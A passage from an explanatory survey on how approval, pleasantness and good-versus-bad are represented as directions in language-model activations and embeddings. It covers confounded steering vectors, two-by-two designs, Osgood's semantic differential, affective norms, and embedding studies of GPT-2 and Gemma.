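where a is the shift that approval causes and p the shift that pleasantness causes. Here the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so v contains all of a and 0.8 of p. Its cosine with the approval axis is 0.53 and with the pleasantness axis 0.85. The researcher would call it an approval direction, though it is mostly pleasantness, and flattery scores more than three times as high as a true diagnosis.

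The usual test wouldn't reveal this, because v has an AUROC of 0.99 on these texts and would score the same on new texts from the same source. It fails only when a true diagnosis is compared with flattery, which happens in 1% of the comparisons between an approved and a disapproved text.

A linear probe could do better in this example, because the first number alone separates the groups perfectly. Real activations are noisier, so pleasantness helps predict the label, and a probe trained only to predict the label will use it.

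Researchers have seen this happen with other concepts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions for the two nearly coincide, so steering an image generator towards neckties also adds facial hair. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a language model experiment on ten AxBench concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. A steering vector built from averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic direction brought the score back to 0.583, which suggests that the problem came from the examples rather than the model.

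The labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) covers models that judged whether one statement contradicts another. On the contradictory items, nearly every success was the answer "contradiction" and nearly every failure was the answer "entailment", so a vector computed by subtracting failures from successes captured a preference for one answer over the other. One remedy it describes is balancing successes and failures within each class.

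### A two-by-two design

The same remedy works for approval. The researcher computes an average for each of the four types of text and gives the four averages equal weight, however many texts stand behind each:

approval = ½ [(approved pleasant − disapproved pleasant) + (approved unpleasant − disapproved unpleasant)]

With the numbers above, each bracket is (1, 0), so the result is (1, 0), which is pure approval. Comparing pleasant with unpleasant texts in the same way gives (0, 2), which is pure pleasantness.

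Comparing the two brackets with each other also helps check whether the model has a single direction for approval. Averaging them would produce a vector even if approval of pleasant things and approval of unpleasant things pointed in different directions.

When the four groups are very unequal in size, a researcher can instead fit one regression that predicts the activations from all the labels. Each label's coefficient estimates that label's contribution with the others held fixed. *ConceptBasis* (2026) does this with images, where a direction built by averaging pictures of airplanes also captures the sky. No method can separate approval from pleasantness without some texts from the rare groups.

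The design controls only for properties the researcher thought of. Varying truth and confidence as well as approval and pleasantness requires sixteen types of text, some of which are hard to write.

### Early tests on moral and hedonic value

Several researchers had already extracted moral directions from language models such as BERT. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023) asked whether a model distinguishes moral value from hedonic value, meaning how good something is for oneself. They used embeddings from GPT-3.5, each of which is a single vector that represents a whole text.

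Both kinds of value could be separated from an unrelated attribute, but not from each other. Winning the lottery received a high moral value and losing one's wallet a low one, though neither is right or wrong. A two-by-two design includes such cases, and here they revealed a confusion that a comparison with an unrelated attribute had missed. They don't show where the confusion arose. GPT-3.5 may have merged the two kinds of value, or the moral direction may have picked up pleasantness from the examples used to derive it, as v did in the invented case.

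Leshinskaya's next study, *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), dealt with this more carefully. It described 17 acts, from very immoral to very moral, at four levels of grammatical error each. A second set of descriptions did not vary the grammar but included a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Its ratings of price and morality had a correlation of 0.73.

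The influence ran mostly one way, since the models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. When Cho and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before rating, the link between morality and grammar fell to 0.16 or less in all eleven models that had shown it.

But moral acts also tend to be pleasant to read about, and in these sentences pleasantness and morality had a correlation of 1.00. Cho and colleagues therefore wrote scenes that pair moral acts with unpleasant circumstances and immoral acts with pleasant ones. In one, a stallholder who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after an old man to return an overpayment. In another, the stallholder has sold out by noon and keeps the money. The correlation fell only to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set, because it is hard to describe a moral act without any emotional tone.

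Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated with its grammar ratings (0.30) and price ratings (0.46) when pleasantness was held fixed statistically, so morality had its own influence in this model. Pleasantness also had its own influence in some models. When Cho and colleagues tested morally neutral scenes, ranging from a hot bath to a dead rat behind a cupboard, price ratings followed pleasantness in 8 of the 19 models whose price ratings had followed morality.

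These checks on pleasantness used the models' ratings, with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of human raters for the rewritten scenes. They did not rebuild the moral direction, which came from subtracting the average for 48 harmful acts from the average for 48 virtuous ones. Saving people is more pleasant to read about than killing them, so that direction may still contain a good deal of pleasantness.

### A small test of a "pro-human" direction

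Soham Padia's *Steering Arena* (2026) is a public competition to find short texts that push an open 32-billion-parameter model along a "pro-human" direction. Padia fitted the direction to 135 pairs of replies covering 15 values, such as fairness and privacy. In each pair, one reply was more considerate than the other. Padia then looked for other things the direction might represent.

Padia's "pro-human" direction had a cosine of 0.002 with a direction for length and 0.000 with one for pleasantness. These values are weaker evidence that it is separate from both than they appear, because Padia had subtracted length and sentiment directions while building it, and two random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.014.

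A more serious worry was that the direction might track action instead of approval. In many training pairs the considerate reply did something and the other did nothing, so this difference alone separated the pairs with a score of 0.84. The direction's cosine with an action direction was 0.15, which is low but about ten times what chance would produce. Padia later rebuilt the direction to exclude action, and the cosine fell to 0.004.

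The most informative control uses six pairs of replies in which both replies are active and assertive and differ only in their effect on people. For example, one reply deals with a problem respectfully and the other does so by humiliating everyone. The kind reply scored higher along the direction in all six pairs, with an average gap about 74% as large as in the training pairs. *Steering Arena* also reports that adding the direction made the model's text kinder, but subtracting it rarely made the text callous.

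Padia first listed dependence on the estimator as an open problem because directions computed from the same pairs by different methods had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40. Padia withdrew that caveat after a re-test planned in advance showed that a difference-of-means direction behaved the same as the probe. A low cosine similarity between estimators therefore doesn't reliably indicate that one of them has found the wrong concept.

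The test used only six pairs. Random guessing would rank all six correctly one time in 64, and the result is compatible with a direction that ranks only about 61% of such pairs correctly. A language model drafted the training pairs, many of which are about workplaces, and they reflect one project's idea of "pro-human" rather than the judgements of a group of people.

The six pairs also don't separate approval from pleasantness. Respect is nicer to read about than humiliation, so a direction for pleasantness could have ranked all six correctly. A better pair would compare someone who tells a friend that their business plan will fail with someone who praises the plan and lets the friend lose their savings.

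## Good versus bad as a dimension of word meaning in human ratings

When people rate many words on scales such as kind to cruel, heavy to light and fast to slow, how good or bad each word seems to them predicts their answers better than any other single factor. Psychologists established this in the 1950s, and researchers have since found a similar dimension in the embeddings that language models compute. The human ratings are a reason to expect a good-versus-bad direction in any system that learns from human text. Researchers can also check such a direction against the published ratings, so it matters whether the raters were expressing approval or something else.

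### The semantic differential

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, came to the study of word meaning from research on synesthesia, in which a sensation in one sense triggers a sensation in another. Heise (2010) recounts in *Surveying Cultures* that people tended to agree on which colours went with a piece of classical music, and agreed even more when they matched colours to mood words without music. Osgood concluded that many of the contrasts people draw are nearly interchangeable, so a few dimensions might cover most of them.

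To test this, Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum developed the semantic differential, described in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). Raters see a word and a line with opposite adjectives at its ends, and they mark one of seven positions between them. *Interpersonal Verbs and Interpersonal Behavior* (Osgood, 1968) gives the example of rating tornados from fair to unfair. The middle position counts as 0, and "slightly", "quite" and "extremely" count as 1, 2 and 3, positive on one side and negative on the other. A word's average ratings on many scales make up its profile. For instance, raters judged both "burning" and "eager" very active, but they rated "burning" hot and a bit bad, and "eager" neither hot nor cold and quite good.

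Factor analysis then looks for a few dimensions, called factors, that account for most of the ratings. If words rated as kind also tend to get high ratings for honest and valuable, the three scales carry much the same information, and one number could replace them. Factor analysis finds the factors that best reproduce the correlations between every pair of scales. In its simplest form, it takes the first principal component of the ratings, then the largest remaining component, and so on. A scale's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related.

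In the most elaborate of the 1957 studies, 100 undergraduates rated 20 concepts on 76 scales drawn from *Roget's Thesaurus*. The same three factors appeared there and in the group's other studies with varied concepts:

| Factor | Typical scales | Share of the extractable variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | good–bad, kind–cruel, pleasant–unpleasant | About half to three-quarters |
| Potency | strong–weak, hard–soft, big–little | About half as much as evaluation |
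| Activity | active–passive, quick–slow, excitable–calm | About the same as potency, or a little less |

These figures are shares of the extractable variance, which is the variation that the factors account for, not all the variation in ratings. They are also rough, because if evaluation accounted for three-quarters of the extractable variance, too little would remain for a potency factor half its size.

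The factors can vary separately. For example, raters judged a hero and a pacifist equally good, but the hero strong and the pacifist weak. The evaluation factor, however, largely merges distinctions that matter for approval. It includes both kind–cruel, which describes how someone treats others, and pleasant–unpleasant, which describes an experience. In Osgood's early work on social concepts, the scales fair–unfair, kind–cruel, valuable–worthless and honest–dishonest all correlated at 0.90 or more with one another. If a language model has a single direction that mixes approval with pleasantness and honesty, it may have learned a mixture already present in people's ratings.

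### Why one factor absorbs so many judgements

Reviewers of the 1957 book objected that the scales don't measure meaning. The linguist Uriel Weinreich proposed that they measure a word's power to produce emotional reactions, and Osgood largely came to agree. Osgood pointed out that "nurse" and "sincere" have nearly the same position on the three factors, though neither word could replace the other in a sentence.

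Osgood argued that the method makes people rely on their feelings. Every rater has to place every concept on every scale, but only a few concepts, such as fire or a river, can literally be hot or cold. To rate defeat as hot or cold, people have to answer metaphorically, using whatever feeling defeat shares with hot or cold. Osgood called this feeling "the common coin of metaphor". Most combinations of concept and scale require metaphor, so the shared feelings produce very large factors, which hide subtler distinctions.

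This implies that the finer distinctions may still be in the data, and Jorma Kuusinen, a Finnish visitor to Osgood's centre, found a way to look for them. He had Finnish ratings on about 60 scales, many of them suited to describing personalities. In the ordinary analysis, evaluation accounted for 52% of the total variance. Moral–immoral had the highest loading on this factor, at 0.98, compared with 0.93 for good–bad. The evaluation factor is therefore closer to approval when people rate personalities than when they rate words in general. But obedient–disobedient (0.96) and predictable–unpredictable (0.94) also had slightly higher loadings than honest–dishonest (0.93), so a direction built from these ratings would score an obedient character about as highly as an honest one.

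Kuusinen then statistically removed the influence of evaluation, potency and activity, analysed what remained, and found six factors of more even size. One grouped honest with trustworthy and faithful, another grouped rational with logical, and a third grouped obedient with predictable. In American ratings of 100 general concepts, the same procedure produced one factor for useful, helpful and needed, and a separate one that combined honest and true with smart and sane.

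People's ratings therefore distinguish honesty from usefulness and obedience, but these distinctions are small compared with the general impression of good or bad. A researcher who takes only the largest dimension in a set of ratings or activations will miss them. Kuusinen's procedure is only a partial remedy, because it also removes the favourable part of each judgement. The remaining ratings show how honest people differ from useful ones, but not how much anyone approves of either.

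### The same factors in 21 communities

Critics also suspected that the three factors were peculiar to English and were carried into other languages when researchers translated the scales. Osgood, William May and Murray Miron responded in *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975), which covered 21 communities, each defined by a language and a place. They included speakers of Dari and Pashto in Afghanistan, Cantonese in Hong Kong, Kannada in India, Finnish, Turkish and Japanese.

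They translated only a list of 100 familiar nouns, such as "bread", "thief" and "Wednesday". In each community the scales came from local speakers:

1. A hundred schoolboys supplied one describing word for each noun, which gave 10,000 answers.
2. A computer program picked out words that the boys used often, applied to many different nouns, and used independently of one another.
3. Ten fluent speakers supplied opposites for the chosen words. Local staff could add a few pairs, and the researchers cut the list to 50 scales.
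4. Two hundred other boys rated the 100 nouns on those scales.

The researchers then put all 1,050 scales into one analysis, which was possible because every community had rated the same nouns. They could check, for example, whether nouns that scored high on a Thai scale also scored high on a Greek one. The first three factors were again evaluation, potency and activity, in that order. Scales from every community contributed strongly to evaluation. Potency was the least widely shared of the three, with rather low loadings in some communities.

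A later test replaced the adjectives with pairs of simple drawings, such as a curved line and a jagged one. Evaluation again appeared in all five countries tested, and it was associated with the contrast between symmetrical and asymmetrical shapes. Potency and activity appeared reasonably clearly in only three.

The raters were boys aged 14 to 18, mostly from city schools, so the study provides little evidence about women or people without schooling. Its main result also concerns the rating scales rather than the things rated. Finding that people everywhere sort things into good and bad doesn't show that they agree on which things are good. Heise reports some striking agreements, such as favourable ratings of love and marriage in several cultures, but also major differences. So even if a model represented good versus bad in much the same way in every language, we still wouldn't know whose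 idea of good it represented.

### Affective norms

Once the three factors seemed well established, researchers stopped deriving them from dozens of scales and asked people to rate words directly on the factors, which they renamed valence, arousal and dominance. The tables of average ratings are called affective norms.

Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published the Affective Norms for English Words, or ANEW, in 1999. An average of about 50 students rated each of its 1,034 words. They used the Self-Assessment Manikin, a picture scale with a row of five cartoon figures for each dimension. The figures range from smiling to frowning for valence, from wide awake to asleep for arousal, and from large to small for dominance. Raters can mark a figure or the gap between two, which makes nine positions. *Relations of social cognition with affective states* gives the example of "anger", which was rated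 low for valence, high for arousal and in the middle for dominance.

Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (a lemma is a word's dictionary form), extended the method to most words a reader is likely to meet. They recruited 1,827 people in the United States, aged 16 to 87, and collected 18 to 30 ratings per dimension for most words.

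In *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (2018), Mohammad had raters look at four words at a time and pick the highest and lowest on one dimension. A word's score depends on how often it was picked as each. Because raters make these choices instead of the numerical ratings used earlier, they don't have to decide what a 7 means. This method, called best–worst scaling, produced the NRC lexicon of about 20,000 words and phrases, whose scores are much more reliable than those in earlier tables. A second version in 2025 covers more than 55,000 terms, but it combines scores from best–worst scaling and numerical ratings, so some researchers still use the first version.

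Researchers usually measure the reliability of these ratings by randomly dividing each word's raters into two groups, averaging each group's ratings, and correlating the two sets of averages. This split-half reliability was 0.99 for valence, 0.92 for arousal and 0.91 for dominance in the norms described in *Age-Related Differences in Affective Norms for Chinese Words (AANC)*. It was only 0.77 for dominance in the 2013 English norms.

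High figures like these are compatible with a good deal of disagreement between individuals, because averaging cancels it out. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of r, the averages of two groups of n people have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 25 raters a reliability of 7.5/8.2, or about 0.91. Heise reviewed studies of how ratings of a single concept vary on the semantic differential. About a quarter of the variation came from lasting differences between people and their biases, a tenth from individual ways of using particular scales, a quarter from passing changes of mind, and two-fifths from random error. About two-thirds of the disagreement, the part due to passing changes and random error, might therefore look different if the same people rated the word again a week later.

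The remaining third matters more for approval, but averages hide it. If half the raters give a word 2 out of 9 and the other half give it 8, its average is 5, the same as for a word that every rater finds neutral. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise* mentions a likely case from Polish norms, where valence ratings varied widely for words connected with surprise. This suggests that some people see surprises as good and others as bad.

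### Whether the three dimensions are independent

Osgood's group found early on that the three factors don't stay separate for every topic. When people rated politicians and policies, the factors merged into one, which the group called "benevolent dynamism". Raters saw the candidates they favoured as good, strong and active, and those they opposed as bad, weak and passive. Darnell argued more generally, in a thesis on the semantic differential, that scales which factor analysis classes as non-evaluative can still express an evaluation of particular things. For example, heaviness is bad in a suitcase but good in an anchor.

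Valence and dominance overlap similarly in the affective norms. *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* compares several sets of norms, and the NRC lexicon is another set.

| Norms | Correlation of valence with dominance |
| --- | --- |
| ANEW | 0.84 |
| Warriner and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Polish | 0.64 |
| NRC lexicon, first version | 0.49 |
| Dutch | 0.27 |

Mohammad suspected that raters in the 2013 study had not fully understood the difference between valence and dominance, because their dominance ratings were only modestly reliable. They may have rated dominance by how much they liked the word, as Heise found some American students did with potency and activity. Random mistakes can't explain the correlation, since they would lower it. The picture scale may add to the problem, because raters use its dominance row to show how much in control they feel, and being in control is usually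 pleasant.

Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Ousiometrics*, argue that the overlap is real and that the traditional dimensions are wrong. They note that the instructions blur them. The ANEW instructions, for instance, listed "bored" as an example of low valence, though boredom is also a state of low arousal. They therefore treated the scores for the 20,006 terms in the first NRC lexicon as raw material and computed new perpendicular axes from them. The largest axis accounts for 55.6% of the variance, the second for 35.3% and the third for 9.1%. After looking at the words at each end, they named the axes goodness, aggression and structure. Goodness combines two of the old dimensions:

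goodness = 0.86 × valence − 0.15 × arousal + 0.48 × dominance

They then turned the first two axes by 45 degrees to obtain power and danger:

power = (goodness + aggression)/√2

danger = (aggression − goodness)/√2

| Word | Power | Danger | Goodness | Aggression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| success | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| murderer | 0.08 | 0.68 | −0.42 | 0.54 |

The two words are almost equally aggressive. On the rotated axes, "success" is nearly pure power and "murderer" nearly pure danger.

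The argument for the rotation rests on word frequency. In seven bodies of English text, including novels, news, Wikipedia, talk radio and Twitter, Dodds and colleagues found that common words lean strongly towards the safe end of the danger axis but show no comparable lean on the power axis. Earlier research had found that people use more positive words than negative ones. On this account, that is a side effect of a preference for safe words.

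But the rotation doesn't remove good versus bad. Power and danger span the same plane as goodness and aggression, so they contain the same information, and goodness still accounts for more variance than either power or danger (45.5% each). The rotation also reintroduces a correlation of −0.22 between power and danger. Because the analysis starts from only three ratings per word, it can't discover a fourth dimension. Dodds and colleagues recommend starting from 20 to 50 simple scales.

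Their related work on fictional characters meets that standard and is better evidence. It analysed ratings of 2,000 characters on 464 traits and again found power and danger, without rotation. The largest dimension ran from fools to heroes, with traits like lazy versus diligent and incompetent versus competent. The second ran from angels to demons, with traits like forgiving versus vengeful and kind versus cruel. Villainous versus heroic fell on the diagonal between the two dimensions.

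This division resembles Martin and White's distinction between social esteem and social sanction. It matters here because people approve of others both for being capable and for being kind. A single direction for good versus bad adds the two together, so a competent but cruel character could score the same as a kind but incompetent one, even though most people would much rather give power to the kind one.

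### Feelings about words and approval of acts

None of the main norms collected ratings of approval. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized* describes how people in the 2013 study rated their feelings while reading each word, from unhappy, annoyed or bored to happy, pleased or hopeful. Someone can feel miserable reading "funeral" and still approve of holding one. For the NRC lexicon, people compared words with each other, but the definition of high valence still used terms such as happiness, pleasure and hopefulness. A direction in a model that predicts these scores is therefore good evidence that the model represents pleasantness, but much weaker evidence that it represents approval.

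Some smaller projects do collect ratings of moral character. *The Words of Affectivity* gives separate ratings of emotion, morality and competence for 400 Polish adjectives, and notes that no earlier norms appeared to combine them. A researcher could use ratings like these to check whether a direction follows morality when emotion is held fixed. But an adjective such as "honest" describes a person in general rather than anything the person did.

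The ratings that come closest to approval belong to affect control theory, a theory of social behaviour that Heise developed from Osgood's work. Heise collected ratings of 650 social identities, such as "doctor" or "thief", and 600 behaviours, such as helping or punishing someone. He changed the scales in two ways to suit these ratings. He put several adjectives at each end, because a single pair can mislead. People rate a lemon −2 on sweet–sour, for example, though their overall evaluation of it is about +1. He also added a step marked "infinitely" at both ends, because people could rate both a friend and God "extremely good" on the old scales.

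The theory is useful here because it also covers whole events. Researchers give people short descriptions of someone doing something to someone else, ask how each participant now seems, and fit equations that predict the new impressions from the original ratings. The equation below is a simplified one with invented weights, for evaluation only:

impression of actor = 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.1(B × O)

A is the usual evaluation of the actor, B of the behaviour and O of the person it is directed at. The last term makes a harsh act look worse when it is done to someone good.

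| Event | A | B | O | Impression of actor | Squared change from A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A teacher helps a child | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A teacher punishes a child | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.24 |
| A teacher punishes a bully | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.6 | 1.96 |
| A bully torments a child | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2.0 | 0 |

The values in the impression column are somewhat like approval because they depend on who did what to whom, which a table of isolated words cannot show. For example, the same punishment lowers the impression of the teacher less when the person punished is a bully.

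The theory predicts behaviour from the last column. It holds that people act to keep events consistent with how their culture's members already feel about the participants, so they keep the total change, called deflection, as small as possible. The full version adds up the squared changes in evaluation, potency and activity for everyone and everything involved. The theory therefore predicts that the teacher will help the child and the bully will torment the child, since both events confirm what people expected. An AI that minimized deflection would stay in character whether that character was good or bad, so anyone who wanted to tie an AI's behaviour to approval would have to use the impressions instead.

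Even the impressions share some of the problems of the older ratings. In Heise's computerized version, the evaluation scale ran from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", but an act like flattery can be nice without being good. Heise also designed these surveys to record what a culture agrees on, so lasting differences of opinion count as error, and researchers may drop raters who depart from the norm or give their answers less weight. This does little harm for "robber", which nearly everyone rates as bad, but for acts that divide a society, such as reporting a relative to the police, it would produce a single score that many people there would reject.

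## Good versus bad and right versus wrong in text embeddings

Affective norms record people's answers to researchers' questions about words. Language models learn from ordinary text, yet their vectors contain much of the same good-versus-bad dimension. Researchers found this dimension first in vectors for single words and later in vectors for sentences, where some also looked for right versus wrong. Most of the directions they found track pleasantness more reliably than approval, often because of the words and test questions they chose.

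### How word use produces the dimension

Embeddings are vectors that represent pieces of text. Methods for learning them rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. *semanticfa* (2026) traces the hypothesis to linguists of the early 1950s and compares it with Wittgenstein's remark that a word's meaning is usually how people use it.

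The skip-gram model, which Google researchers introduced in 2013, applies the idea directly. Each word starts with a random vector. The model goes through a large body of text, predicts each word's neighbours from its vector, and adjusts the vector slightly when the prediction is poor. Words that have similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

To see how good versus bad gets into such vectors, suppose we skip the training and count how often four words occur near three others. The counts are invented.

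| Word | Near "enjoyed" | Near "suffered" | Near "food" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| picnic | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| honeymoon | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| famine | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| lawsuit | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The two pleasant words average (8.5, 1, 4) and the two unpleasant ones (0.5, 7, 4), so the difference of means is (8, −6, 0). The food counts cancel out, leaving a direction that runs from suffering to enjoyment. Along this direction, "flattery", with counts of (6, 1, 0), scores 42, and "vaccination", with (1, 5, 0), scores −22. Real text also contains neighbouring words that would rank the two the other way, such as "insincere" and "recommended", but a direction built from pleasant and unpleasant words gives them little weight.

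In the skip-gram vectors that Google released, each word has 300 numbers. Across 12,344 words, human ratings of valence correlate reliably with 208 of those numbers, but never above 0.39 with any one of them, so the information is spread across many numbers. Principal component analysis combines some of this information, and the fifth-largest component correlates with valence at 0.50. "Picturesque", "splendid" and "magnificent" are at its pleasant end, and "harmful" and several anatomical terms are at the other, so the component seems to track attractiveness more than approval.

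Larger components follow how common a word is (0.42) and how concrete it is (0.64). Good versus bad is therefore an important dimension of these vectors, but not the largest, which it was in Osgood's ratings. This difference makes sense because Osgood's raters had to say whether defeat is hot or cold and relied on their feelings, whereas a model that predicts neighbouring words also has to capture whether a word names a machine part or is an insult.

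### Valence in GPT-2

Skip-gram vectors are the same wherever a word appears. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, tested models whose vectors change with the surrounding sentence, mainly GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is far weaker than current models. They scored each word by comparing its vector with those of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words:

score(w) = (mean cosine with pleasant words − mean cosine with unpleasant words) / spread of all the cosines

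They then correlated the scores with human ratings of valence. Older fixed vectors had reached 0.88 on this kind of test. GPT-2 reached 0.87 at the eighth of its twelve layers, with every word placed in the sentence "This is ___" and the two largest principal components removed. GPT-Neo, a larger open model, reached 0.89.

Wolfe and Caliskan also report 0.90 and 0.93 for the two models when each word is placed in a sentence such as "It is very pleasant to think of ___". They chose each sentence to match the word's human rating, so the sentence revealed part of that rating. All these figures come from a list of 399 words, most of them very pleasant or very unpleasant. On Warriner and colleagues' much longer list of rated words, GPT-2 reached 0.70 for words it stores whole and at most 0.46 for rarer words it splits into pieces.

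The sentences were more informative when they contradicted the word, for instance by calling a very unpleasant thing very pleasant to think of. At the eighth layer, contradictory sentences changed the correlation by no more than 0.01 compared with neutral ones. By the eleventh layer, the correlation was 0.55 with contradictory sentences and 0.76 with neutral ones, because the later layers had mixed information from the sentence into the word's representation. A representation of approval would also have to include context, since people approve of acts in context, but this mixing means that a direction built from isolated words may fit a model's early layers better than its later ones.

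In the last layer, the correlation in neutral sentences fell to 0.32. Eight of the vector's 768 numbers had grown so large that they made up more than 80% of its length and obscured the rest. After Wolfe and Caliskan removed the eight largest principal components, the correlation rose to 0.76. A researcher who tested only the raw last layer might have concluded that GPT-2 no longer represented valence.

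### Twenty-eight scales in newer models

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) repeated Osgood's analysis on the embedding matrices of recent language models. An embedding matrix is the table that holds each token's vector before any layer has changed it. They mainly studied three of Google's open Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

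The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, who rated 360 words on 40 scales, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues kept the 301 words that the models store as single tokens and 28 of the scales. They dropped the deserving–undeserving scale, which is closer to approval than most, because they couldn't find enough pairs of opposites to build a direction for it.

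For each remaining scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and averaged the differences after scaling each to the same length:

d = average of (positive word − negative word) / |positive word − negative word|

A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and d. These scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. These correlations are well below the figures for GPT-2, but the tests differ a good deal. Most of the 28 scales are subtler than pleasantness, and the words were not chosen to be extreme.

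The correlations between scales matched the survey better than the scores themselves did. If people tended to rate the same words as both soft and kind, the model's scores on those two scales usually rose together too. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales in the survey and in Gemma 3 12B, and the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82. The scales' directions in the model overlapped in the same pattern. Many pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.05, but many others had one between 0.1 and 0.3, far more than chance would produce in a space of thousands of dimensions.

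Kozlowski and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the scores. If the 28 scales were unrelated, the first three components would account for about 11% of the variance. They accounted for 40–55% in the models and for more in the survey.

| Component | In the survey | In the Gemma models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Good–bad, healthy–sick | Good–bad |
| Second | Weakness versus power | Colorful–blank, savory–bland |
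| Third | Movement versus stillness | Excited–calm, fast–slow |

The first component is clearly Osgood's evaluation factor, and the third is roughly his activity factor. Kozlowski and colleagues call the second vibrancy because its extreme words in the models are "spicy", "fiery" and "charming" at one end and "plain", "slow" and "base" at the other. It does not match Osgood's remaining factor, potency.

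This three-dimensional solution describes the words' scores on 28 scales that psychologists and sociologists find interesting, not the embeddings as a whole. When the analysis covered the full skip-gram vectors, valence ranked fifth. Around half the variance in the scores lies outside the three components, so the scores may also contain finer distinctions like the ones Kuusinen found in human ratings.

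### What happens to the other scales when a word moves

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether overlapping directions affect what a model says. They asked each model whether it associated a word more with one adjective or its opposite, and recorded the probability it gave to each. Then they moved the word's vector along one of the 28 directions by 35% of its length, scaled it back to its original length, and asked about all the other adjective pairs.

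Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. They averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. In the larger models, they were smaller but followed the same pattern.

The geometry predicts this. If f and g are directions of length 1 and a vector moves by c along f, its score along g changes by

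c × cos(f, g)

If the cosine is 0.3, the word moves 30% as far along g as along f. Training that pushed a model along an approval direction would therefore probably push it along the pleasantness direction too, and researchers could estimate in advance how far. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) projects other psychological concepts onto fixed directions for valence, arousal and dominance, which is a convenient way to make that estimate.

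An overlap of this size is easy to remove. Subtracting cos(f, g) × g from f gives a new direction perpendicular to g, and moving a vector along it leaves the score on g unchanged. The new direction keeps about 95% of f's length when the cosine is 0.3, but only 44% when it is 0.9, and then little of the original concept may be left. Most of the overlaps in Gemma were small, like the 0.3 example.

But Kozlowski and colleagues argue that removing overlaps damages the concepts. They tried whitening, which removes shared variation by stretching and squeezing the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. The match with human ratings fell by about 20%. They interpret this to mean that kindness and beauty overlap in the model because they overlap in human thought, so removing beauty from the kindness direction also removes part of what people mean by kindness.

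That argument is good if the aim is to reproduce people's ratings, but weaker if the aim is to tie an AI's values to approval, because these ratings partly reflect a general liking that carries over from one quality to another. Someone who rates a stranger as kind because the stranger is beautiful is making a mistake that an AI would do better not to copy.

It is also unclear how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the words used to define the directions. Nearly all the word pairs behind the kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly directions contrast something pleasant with something unpleasant, so both directions would pick up pleasantness even in a model that represented kindness and beauty entirely separately. The side effects show that the directions are mixed, as Kozlowski and colleagues say, but showing that the concepts are mixed would require a two-by-two design that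 varies kindness and pleasantness independently. Such a design is hard to build from single words because English has few words for unpleasant kindness.

### Whether sentiment runs in a straight line

A direction assumes that a concept varies along a straight line, with neutral texts somewhere in the middle. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, tested this for sentiment, and also tested whether a direction found in one kind of text works in another. They used three collections that people had rated for valence:

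- EmoBank, with 10,062 sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides
- 2,895 Facebook posts
- Fiction4, with 6,300 sentences and lines from Sylvia Plath's poems, Ernest Hemingway's prose, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns published between 1798 and 1873

For each collection, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean embedding of sentences rated at least one standard deviation below average from the mean embedding of those rated at least one above. They then ranked sentences along each direction and compared the result with the human ranking. The directions ranked sentences almost as well in the other two collections (a rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.67) as in their own (0.66 to 0.70), even when the direction came partly from nineteenth-century Danish hymns and the sentences were modern Facebook posts.

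This result is some evidence that a direction can meet the condition of keeping its meaning across contexts, but the test was fairly easy in two ways. The small multilingual embedding model was trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so some agreement between languages was built in, and Danish and English are closely related. Moral judgements also may not carry over between languages as easily as sentiment does.

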